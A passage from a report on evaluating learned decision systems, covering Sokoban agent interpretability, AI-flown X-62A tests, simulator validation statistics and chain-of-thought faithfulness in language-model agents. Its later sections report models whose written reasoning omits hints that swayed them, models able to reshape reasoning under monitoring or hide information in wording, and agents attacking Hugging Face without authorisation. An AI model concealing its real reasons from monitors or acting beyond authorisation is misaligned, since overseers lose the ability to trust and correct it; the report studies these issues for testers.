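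The group's next study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), corrected part of the earlier account. It found that individual channels (the same one of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares) directly represent moves in a particular direction. Probes had mixed these channels with others that only happened to correlate with the moves, and the researchers call what probes find "predictive, not causal". When they tried to change the agent's next move, editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for a probe. For box movements, the rates were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. A probe can therefore pass an intervention test and still be partly wrong about which activations matter.

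Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out from the network's weights how it builds a plan. It starts short path segments at boxes and targets, extends them a few squares at a time, cuts back those that hit obstacles, and lets the strongest of the competing paths suppress the others. Their account predicts that the network favours whichever path connects first, which is usually the shortest. Few people would have predicted this from watching the agent, because every step slightly reduces the reward, which would seem to favour comparing path lengths. The researchers used the prediction to make the agent take the longer of two paths. This is close to what IDA wants from a decision model, because the researchers correctly predicted an unfamiliar failure from its cause.

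The account is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels. When they erased the stored contents of the 59 channels they had identified with plans, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37, including the 21 unexplained ones, lowered it by 10.5%, so channels not identified with plans also affect whether the agent succeeds.

### From games to fielded systems

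These methods worked under unusually helpful conditions. Sokoban has a small grid, and the network's activations line up with it square by square, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for and where. A drone's network has no comparable grid or agreed set of concepts to guide the search. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so testers who don't suspect that shadows affect the drone's decisions won't train a probe for them.

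The Sokoban agents also saw the whole board, and the game followed fixed rules. A fielded system has to interpret noisy sensor data, and may make a sound plan based on a wrong reading of the situation. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Larger systems are even harder to analyse. Taufeeque and colleagues note that one detailed study of a language model produced explanations that hold only for particular prompts.

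Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks of the same design, trained separately, and a simple program could label the channels. A team that understood one version of a system might therefore not have to start again after every retraining, provided the design stayed the same.

AI systems can now do part of the analysis too. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. Du and Chung divided the study by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the agents, working without internet access, rediscovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%). That study had been public for more than a year, so it may have been in the underlying language models' training data. But other research systems built on the same models recovered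 at most 19.2% of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The agents were better at finding information with probes than at showing that it affected behaviour, and they missed the fact that the network plans from both ends. Showing the effect matters more to a tester, because a probe without an intervention leaves the cause of the behaviour in doubt. Du and Chung also gave the agents a well-posed question that was known to have an interesting answer, whereas testers can't be sure that a new weapon contains a readable plan.

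Editing activations also requires the kind of access that the developers IDA dealt with had refused to give. The CoinRun tests needed much less access, since the researchers only had to move the coin and make the wall permeable. A test team could run similar tests on a black-box system in a simulator if it had some idea of which features had always appeared together in training.

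## Flying AI pilots on the X-62A

Agents trained in much the same way as game-playing agents have been flying a fighter aircraft, the X-62A, since December 2022. Mistakes are more dangerous in a fighter than in a game, where an agent can fail repeatedly without damaging anything.

The AI agents that flew the X-62A came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme begun in 2019, and their task was dogfighting, or combat within visual range. ACE moved learned decision software from the simulator to a full-sized aircraft, where testers could find out how far to trust the simulator's predictions. The flights went well, but the published accounts cover the agents' safety and skill much more than how they decide.

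### From the simulator to the aircraft

At ACE's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, agents from several developers fought one another in simulated F-16s. Heron Systems' agent won, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that ACE's agents learned through "billions" of simulations, with rewards for doing the right thing. *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, describes a league in which the best agents face increasingly capable opponents.

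The early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and engineers added these only before the live flights. Until then, an agent could have won with a turn that would break a real F-16, and its victories over human pilots would not have exposed the problem.

The live flights used the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and an upgrade let it take commands from an agent as if it were the simulated aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the suppliers of agents for the first flights. The agents fought simulated opponents. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it, which saved at least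 a year.

Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. These flights served both ACE and a second programme, in which agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range. ACE had made 21 flights over three test periods by September 2023, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

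That September, an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Kohler gives 21 flights as the campaign's total, but Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights, so it is unclear whether the figure includes them.

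The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights and reprogrammed the agents almost daily. This was good for development, but it makes the flights harder to use as evidence about any one agent, because a decision model that fitted an agent one day might not have fitted it after the next day's changes. The number of lines changed also doesn't measure how much the agents' behaviour changed, because engineers can retrain a neural network, and so change its choices, without altering any code.

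### Safety pilots and automatic limits

Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time. According to Kohler, they never had to during the dogfights, and ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters the same about the earlier flights.

The aircraft also had automatic "safety trips", which enforced limits on how it could fly, helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft, and restricted the use of weapons. According to Shield AI, the conditions for stopping an engagement included flying below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. An official with the second programme said the trips let his team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

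DARPA and the Air Force do not appear to have published how often a trip ended a run, and outsiders cannot work it out from the pilots' record. The number would be useful because a trip can stop an agent just before it makes a mistake, in which case the flight is safe only because of the trip. An official in DARPA's video did say that the agents never violated the training rules, which cover both safety and ethical norms.

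In September 2024 the Test Pilot School flew a gentler kind of limit, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe in detail. The software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn. While that turn would keep the aircraft well inside its limits, the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, the software blends the turn into the pilot's commands:

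command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × command for the turn

Here λ rises from almost 0 when the margin is large to 1 when none is left. A human pilot flew all 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and inside its permitted area, but it slightly exceeded its g-force limit.

### Where flight differed from simulation

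The g-force result is a rare published case in which researchers traced a difference between model and flight to its cause. The team had set limits of 0.2 g and 4 g, and its model of the aircraft assumed that

rate of change of g = (commanded g − actual g) ÷ τ

where τ is a constant that sets how quickly the aircraft responds. Under this equation, the actual g-force approaches the commanded value but never passes it, so capping the command at 4 g should have capped the actual force at 4 g. In flight, the force went over by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues explain that the aircraft's real actuators behave in more complicated ways than the equation allows. They suggest either a more complex actuator model or a margin below the limit.

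This was an error in the model of the aircraft. A human was flying, so it is not evidence about how an AI agent decides. However, training on the same equation would never have exposed an agent to an overshoot.

The published information about the agents themselves is much vaguer. DARPA quoted Hefron in 2023 as saying that the team "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", but he did not say what they were. Shield AI says that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one" and gives one example. Test pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb for limiting closing speed according to range. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety.

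Shield AI does not give the closing speeds, so it is hard to tell what went wrong. The agent may have closed faster in flight than in the simulator, in which case the simulator was inaccurate. Or it may have closed equally fast in both, and the speed caused concern only when there was a real aircraft in front of it. In that case, the simulator predicted the behaviour correctly, and the fault was in what the training rewarded.

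### Have Remy and the tests of 2026

In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin ran a project called Have Remy, mainly to find out whether agents' skills carry over from simulation to flight. The agents' task was to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin first developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied properties. James Wang, one of the test engineers, said the hope was that the real aircraft's properties would lie within the range the agents had already met.

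The best agents moved on to increasingly realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of half a dozen live flights. A crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent flew until it dodged a simulated missile, was hit by it or exceeded a safety limit.

The fighter pilots were familiar with most of the manoeuvres, but not all. Instead of banking left and pulling to go left, the agent once banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Students had watched the agents in a cockpit simulator beforehand, but Wang does not say whether this manoeuvre had appeared there. It is therefore unclear whether the simulator was right and only the crew's expectations were wrong, or whether something about real flight had changed the agent's behaviour.

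Lockheed Martin claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" from more than 100 test points, and the participants agreed that the agents had transferred from simulation to real flight. The company has released no figures on how closely flight and simulation matched. According to The Aviationist (2026), the project tested algorithms for measuring how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the air. Results from those algorithms would be most useful to a tester.

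Two more projects flew in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, agents made 27 practice intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, as Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reports. The agents used readings from a real infrared sensor on the aircraft, which Lockheed Martin (2026) presents as the main advance. To predict such an agent's behaviour, a simulator has to reproduce the sensor's errors as well as the aircraft's motion. The second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed an agent from an outside developer and tested stricter safety rules, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

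The X-62A's results also feed into Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A had flown with an inert air-to-air missile by February 2026, and testers have paired an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, with an F-22. According to The Aviationist, the present designs take off, patrol along preset waypoints and land by themselves, while later versions are meant to evade missiles. In August 2026 the Air Force was nearing a possible decision on which companies would take part in the programme's second stage. These aircraft carry no safety pilot, so testers will lack a safeguard that ACE had on every flight.

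### What the flights validated

Successful flights could support a claim about the aircraft simulation, the agent's performance or a decision model. The public evidence is very uneven:

| Object of the claim | Published evidence | Evidence not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft simulation | The g-force overshoot; general remarks about differences in ACE | How closely the agents' simulators matched flight |
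| Agent's performance | Safety record; Shield AI's standards for readiness | Dogfight results; how often Have Remy's agents escaped |
| Decision model | None | Any stated model, its predictions and its fidelity |

Before live flight, Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90% of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Hefron would not give the results of the live dogfights because they are classified. Shield AI's president told The War Zone that its agent wins 99.9% of engagements, but did not say whether any of these were live.

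HAVE HEAT's 27 intercepts would be modest evidence even if all of them succeeded. If they were independent and flown by the same version of the agent, the team could claim with 95% confidence a success rate of at least 89% in conditions like those over Edwards in April. An agent with an 89% success rate would have just under a 5% chance of succeeding 27 times in a row (0.89²⁷).

No published account of ACE, Have Remy or HAVE HEAT includes a decision model validated by comparing its predictions with what the agent did. Testers ran the agents in simulators before flying them, but a behavioural simulation is not a decision model. Shield AI came closer by asking in debriefs whether pilots could anticipate the agent's decisions. A pilot who can has some decision model in mind, but the company has not published the answers.

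A decision model may exist in classified files. But in 2024 James Valpiani, then commander of the Test Pilot School, called aspects of machine learning "not fully understandable" and said there was no civil or military route to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

### Estimating the discrepancy

"Some differences" is not much use to a tester, who needs to know how large the differences are and in which conditions they arise. For each condition, testers can write

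live result = simulated result + discrepancy + noise

The simulated result is an average over many runs. Noise is the scatter between repeated flights in the same condition, from causes such as wind. The discrepancy is the difference that would remain if testers could average over an unlimited number of flights.

Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, recommend accrediting a simulator partly by showing a statistically significant correlation between its outputs and real observations. Correlation is too weak a test by itself. If an aircraft always flew 500 feet lower than the simulator predicted, the two sets of altitudes would correlate perfectly, but an agent that stayed just above a 10,000-foot minimum in simulation would drop below it in the air. Testing for a statistically significant difference is also inadequate, because a test based on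 only a few flights will often miss even a large discrepancy. A team could therefore improve its chance of passing by flying less.

A Bayesian calculation can provide the separate estimate that the IDA researchers wanted for each condition. Before the flights, testers state how large they think the discrepancy might be. They update that belief with the flight results, then calculate the probability that the discrepancy is within an acceptable margin.

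Suppose the prior belief about the discrepancy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The noise has standard deviation σ, and n flights differ from the simulation by d on average. The updated belief is then also normal, with

variance v = 1 ÷ (1/s² + n/σ²)

mean m = v × n × d ÷ σ²

If the acceptable margin is M in either direction, the probability of acceptable agreement is

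Φ((M − m) ÷ √v) − Φ((−M − m) ÷ √v)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The following example uses invented data. An agent approaches a target from behind, and testers measure its closing speed at a range of 3,000 feet. They will accept a discrepancy of up to 20 knots. They set s at 30 knots and know from experience that σ is about 20 knots.

When the target flies straight, the simulator predicts 100 knots. Four live runs give 84, 124, 95 and 121 knots, an average of 106, so d is 6. The variance is 1 ÷ (1/900 + 4/400) = 90, which makes the standard deviation about 9.5 knots. The mean is 90 × 4 × 6 ÷ 400 = 5.4 knots. The probability that the discrepancy is within 20 knots is therefore

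Φ(1.54) − Φ(−2.68) ≈ 0.93

The same calculation for three other conditions gives the rest of this table:

| Target's behaviour | Simulated speed | Live runs | Average live speed | Estimated discrepancy | Probability within 20 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight | 100 | 4 | 106 | +5.4 (± 9.5) | 93% |
| Turns gently | 90 | 4 | 125 | +31.5 (± 9.5) | 11% |
| Turns hard | 70 | 1 | 80 | +6.9 (± 16.6) | 73% |
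| Reverses its turn | 75 | 0 | None | 0 (± 30) | 50% |

If the team requires a 90% probability, it can rely on the simulator only when the target flies straight. The simulator is probably wrong about gentle turns, so engineers should find out why. For hard turns, the team mostly needs more flights. If the average difference stayed at 10 knots, six runs in total would bring the probability above 90%.

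The prior can strongly affect the result when there are few flights. If the team had been more confident in its simulator and set s at 10 knots, the same four flights would have given a probability of 64% for gentle turns instead of 11%. Anyone relying on such a figure should therefore see the prior and how a more sceptical one would change the result.

Checking a success rate takes more flights than checking a measurement. Suppose an agent escapes 90% of missiles in simulation, and the team will accept a difference of ten percentage points in live flight, the margin Wojton and Porter used as an example. The agent then escapes in 18 of 20 live runs, exactly the predicted rate. If the team initially treated every success rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is within the margin is only 82%. Have Remy's agents would have had about 20 runs each if five agents had shared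 100 test points equally.

Testers need fewer flights if they assume that the discrepancy is similar in similar conditions, because results for gentle turns then also inform the estimate for hard ones. This assumption is reasonable for errors in aerodynamics but riskier for an agent's decisions, since a small change in the situation may lead the agent to choose a completely different manoeuvre.

A large discrepancy also has more than one possible cause. If the real aircraft responds a little more slowly than the simulated one, it will soon be in a slightly different position, where the agent may choose differently. To separate the causes, engineers could give the agent the sensor readings recorded in flight and the same starting state. If it issues the same commands as it did in the air, its software is behaving consistently, and the difference came from the simulated aircraft or its surroundings.

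All of this validates the simulator and the agent running in it. To validate a decision model, testers would replace the simulated result in the equation with the decision model's prediction. For example, a model in which the agent sets its closing speed from the range alone would predict the same speed at 3,000 feet whether the target flew straight or turned. In the invented data, the live averages for these two cases were 106 and 125 knots. This is weak evidence against the model, and a few more flights could settle whether it is wrong.

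### Searching for sharp changes in behaviour

With so few live flights, the choice of test conditions matters. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to help test ranges make better use of their few live tests. Tate recommended it for rule-based systems, and naval testers have used it on unmanned underwater vehicles. The laboratory also supplied an agent for ACE, but the tool does not appear in the public accounts of ACE.

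It searches for performance boundaries, which *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* defines as places where a small change in the test set-up greatly changes the vehicle's behaviour. With some detail from a patent, *Determining Performance of Autonomy Decision-Making Engines*, the method runs roughly as follows:

1. Testers describe the mission, the environment and the vehicle, and decide how to score a run.
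2. The tool runs the autonomy software through some simulated scenarios and fits a surrogate model to the results. This surrogate predicts the score, not the agent's actions.
3. It uses the surrogate to pick more scenarios where the score seems to change steeply, runs them and updates the surrogate.
4. It groups the scenarios by score. A boundary lies wherever neighbouring scenarios belong to different groups.
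5. It ranks scenarios by their distance from a boundary, so that engineers can pick some for live tests or for improving the software.

A made-up case with one factor shows why this saves runs. Suppose an agent escapes missiles launched from far away but not from nearby, with the boundary somewhere between 0 and 32 miles. Testing every quarter mile would take about 128 runs. If testers instead try the middle of the remaining range each time, they can locate the boundary to within a quarter mile in seven runs.

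The shortcut works only if there is one boundary. If the change is at 9 miles but the agent also fails between 25 and 26 miles, the search will try 16 miles, then 8, then 12, and never test beyond 16 miles again. A search tool therefore must make some of its runs far from any boundary it has already found. This may be particularly important for neural networks, which could have many small, irregular regions of failure that a fitted surface would smooth over.

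Testers who find the boundary at 9 miles know where distance starts to matter, but not why. The agent might turn too late or misjudge the missile's path. Or no manoeuvre might work from closer than 9 miles, in which case the boundary comes from physics rather than the agent's decisions. Participants in Have Remy said that evasion was impossible in some of their scenarios. Testers could check by having a computer search for any manoeuvre that escapes from 8 miles. If one exists, the agent's decision is at fault.

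An agent can also change how it decides without changing its score. It might escape from the left with an ordinary turn at one speed, and with the strange push to the outside at a slightly higher speed. A search that only records whether the agent escapes would find no boundary between the two. Testers could instead search for changes in what the agent does, such as which way it first rolls. If the direction flips at a certain speed, they can hold everything else constant and look for the information that triggered the flip.

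The tool finds these boundaries in simulation, so errors in the simulator will move them. If the real aircraft turns slightly worse than the simulated one, a boundary at 9 miles might really be at 10. An agent tested at 9.5 miles would then escape in simulation and fail in flight. Near a boundary, testers will learn more by comparing the missile's miss distance than by comparing hits and escapes.

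A team with a decision model could use the same kind of search to find where the model's predictions fail, as Porter and colleagues wanted. The team would score each simulated run on whether the model correctly predicted the agent's choice, and the search would look for conditions in which the model's fidelity suddenly falls. Those conditions would be good candidates for live flights, and they would mark the limits within which an official might accredit the model.

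## Language-model agents and their stated reasons

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it memory and tools, such as searchable databases, and letting it take successive steps towards a goal. Unlike the systems in the earlier cases, such an agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. In this chain of thought, the agent may name the information it is using and explain why one option is better than another. A decision model contains much the same things, so testers could obtain a candidate model by reading the text. They would still have to find out whether the stated reasons are the real causes of the agent's choices.

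### Agents for military command

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how armed forces could test such agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They ran no trials, so their conclusions come from comparing the assumptions behind the practices with what agents are designed to do.

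A tester who grades only a language-model agent's final recommendation will miss cases where the agent reached an acceptable recommendation by an unsafe or invalid route. That route, called a trajectory, is the whole sequence of reasoning steps, searches, tool commands and messages that leads to the recommendation. Each step feeds the next, so small variations early on can produce quite different plans from identical inputs. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, it may also behave differently next month even if nobody has changed its software.

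If an agent reorders a command's priorities, the new list will look the same whether the agent responded to fresh intelligence or misread what the commander wanted. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the trajectory, meaning the steps the agent took to produce the list. Software can check the recorded steps against rules about order and permitted actions, even when the wording differs from run to run. Where no fixed rule is available, another language model can act as a judge and score the reasoning and tool commands against written criteria. But in the first test of such judges against expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can change when somebody rewords the criteria without changing the meaning. Altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged has also raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard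 and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying an agent.

The paper treats written reasoning as part of the record to be judged and doesn't propose it as a decision model. To use it as one, testers would have to generalise, because each piece of reasoning explains only one decision. Suppose an agent recommends holding back a tank company and writes that the company is low on fuel. Testers could turn this into a rule, such as "the agent holds back any company with less than a quarter of its fuel", and use it to predict the agent's later recommendations. If the company's fuel level didn't affect the original recommendation, those predictions will probably fail.

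### Planting a known cause

Testers can check a stated reason more easily if they already know one of the real causes, and they can make sure of that by planting one. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their main results and applies a similar method to 12 models whose weights are public. Young's procedure was as follows:

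1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If its answer changes to the one in the hint, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A classifier reads the reasoning from the second run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

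This tests a stated decision model directly, because testers can tell that the hint mattered by comparing two answers, without relying on the language model's explanation. If the reasoning omits the hint, testers know it omits a cause of the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete. When reinforcement learning increased the models' use of hints, their reasoning mentioned that use less than 2% of the time.

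Young's models did better on the whole, although they varied enormously. Across 498 questions and five kinds of hint in words, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the kind of hint and on who was judging:

| What the hint claimed | Faithfulness, single judge | Faithfulness, keywords and panel |
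|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The single judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method counted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases, then sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The reasoning probably often mentioned that opinion but then gave some other argument for the answer, so the phrase search would count it and the single judge would not. Young compared the methods with each other but did not check either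 against human judgements.

The single judge gave DeepSeek-R1 a faithfulness rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges used different criteria. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hints and judging method used.

Even a correct rate says little until testers work out how much to infer when the reasoning doesn't mention something. Suppose a certain kind of hint determines 30% of an agent's answers, and the reasoning never mentions the hint when it had no effect. With a faithfulness of 25%, the chance that the hint determined an answer whose reasoning doesn't mention it is

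(0.30 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70) ≈ 24%

The tester started at 30%, so reading the reasoning has hardly helped. At 89.9% faithfulness the figure falls to about 4%, which is much more useful.

In an experiment that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that its reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other agents are similar, their reasoning may leave out the shortcuts that make them look competent in testing, such as the IDA car's reliance on rising ground.

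### Applying the test to a command agent

The same method should work for military planning, though planning is very different from answering exam questions. A tester could give the agent that allocates tank companies two versions of a situation, identical except for a note that a senior general favours one company. If the note changes the recommendation but the agent discusses only fuel in its reasoning, the stated decision model omits a cause of the recommendation.

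The tester would first need to know how often the recommendation changes when nothing else does. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers counted as influenced by the hint may have changed by chance. Richard and colleagues recommend running the agent repeatedly with the same software, tools and starting memory to measure this variation.

In an invented example, an agent gives different recommendations in 20% of pairs of identical runs. The tester then runs 40 pairs in which only one version contains the general's note, and the recommendation changes in 14. Chance alone would produce about eight changes, and 14 or more only about 2% of the time. The note probably affects the recommendation, but the tester can't tell which of the 14 changes it caused. So if one explanation doesn't mention the general, a reader can't conclude that the explanation is wrong.

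Memory needs a similar test because an agent that tracks enemy positions may carry its own inferences from one watch to the next without marking them as inferences. Its reasoning might then cite an enemy submarine that no sensor detected. Richard and colleagues describe state fuzzing, in which testers alter the agent's memory while keeping the environment and tools the same. If removing one remembered item changes the recommendation in repeated runs, that item is a cause of the recommendation, whether or not the agent's reasoning mentions it.

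Testers can also look for contradictions without planting hints. For example, they could ask an agent whether convoy A will arrive before convoy B, then ask whether B will arrive before A. If it answers yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one argument does not explain how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions and found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

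### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hints reveal that a reason is missing, but not what the model did instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

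The tracing showed a different method. One path through the network estimated that the answer was near 92. A parallel path computed the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers found these paths using a technique that *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes in detail. Individual neurons in a language model usually do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network. Its 30 million components, called features, are each active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "ends in 9". For a given question, the researchers drew a diagram of how the active features affected one another, leaving out those that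 contributed little.

The diagram describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude until somebody tests it on Claude. The researchers tested it by changing features and watching the output, much as others had edited the plans of Sokoban agents. In one test, Claude had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The diagram suggested that Claude first identified Texas and then found its capital. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

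Researchers tested Claude's addition table on a citation from the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the publication year. The volume number was 36, and volume 1 had appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Suppressing the feature for "6 plus 9" changed the prediction. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the year to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

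This is good evidence that the table is real and that Claude uses it well beyond simple sums. The swap alone does not rule out the school method, because 9 plus 9 also carries a 1 and both methods would give 1998. Swapping in a pair that carries nothing, such as "1 plus 2" for "6 plus 9" in the original sum, would distinguish the two methods. The school method would give 83, since the tens would lose the carried 1, and the traced method would give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3. The main evidence against the school method is the diagram, in which the estimate and the last digit come from separate paths.

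Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a "small fraction of the mechanisms". The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so every diagram includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also can't explain why the network's attention patterns arise, because it takes them as given. These patterns control how information moves between words. The researchers could not say exactly how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

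*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides some independent support for the account of addition. It reports the same types of features in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that traces individual neurons without training a replacement.

The addition case is weaker evidence against written reasoning than it may seem, because Claude gave its explanation after the answer. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those words would have been part of its input for the rest of the sum and might well have affected the result. An explanation an agent gives in a debrief is therefore less trustworthy than the reasoning it wrote while deciding. Testers should record both and not treat them as interchangeable.

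### Stronger models in 2026

A model's written reasoning is most likely to contain the real causes of its decision when the model can't do the task without it, but models can do more and more tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them write out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes. That task length has doubled roughly every year for six years, and Gould and Ward's median forecast is that it could pass seven minutes by 2028, though they stress the uncertainty.

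People make some very serious decisions in under three minutes. The RAF board estimated that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. The questions in the study were mostly academic, so the three-minute figure doesn't transfer directly to air defence, but a language-model agent might be able to make a decision like the crew's without writing out any reasoning. If it did write out its reasoning, testers could not assume that the decision depended on it.

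The leading developers have reported problems with their own newest models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, collected these reports, focusing on monitorability, which is whether a model's reasoning is good enough for a monitor to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said that the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but described its reasoning as still legible and informative. Anthropic has also raised concerns about its most powerful models, although its internal audits suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less frequent in more capable ones.

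Developers also measure whether a model can reshape its reasoning when it knows it is being monitored. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can do this substantially better than the two earlier models it was compared with. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it, but testers can no longer assume it can't hide a reason.

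The evidence does not suggest that faithfulness declines steadily as models get larger or newer. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and its faithfulness, and DeepSeek's newer model did better than its older one. But Young's study covered only models released by early 2026, and most of the evidence about the strongest models comes from the companies that sell them. Davies and Bearman found that no developer publishes a full set of measurements, and that developers are hard to compare because their methods differ.

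### What the text can support

The best argument for using written reasoning is that it sometimes reveals things that actions don't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. A single explanation in which an agent proposes breaking a rule gives a tester a strong reason to investigate, even if most explanations are incomplete.

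Testers can also use an agent's stated reasons to choose which rival decision models to test. A tester who reads that the agent held back a company because of fuel can vary the fuel first, which takes much less work than screening every factor. Explanations may help people predict behaviour even when they are incomplete, as Mayne and colleagues argue in an evaluation of 18 leading models cited by Davies and Bearman.

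A model's stated reasoning can mislead testers in several ways, and each needs a different check. The model may settle on an answer first and then construct a plausible argument for it, which testers can expose by using hints. It may need to produce text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Testers can look for this by deleting or corrupting steps and seeing whether the decision changes as the argument implies it should. Finally, the text may carry hidden information in its choice of words. If performance drops when testers paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

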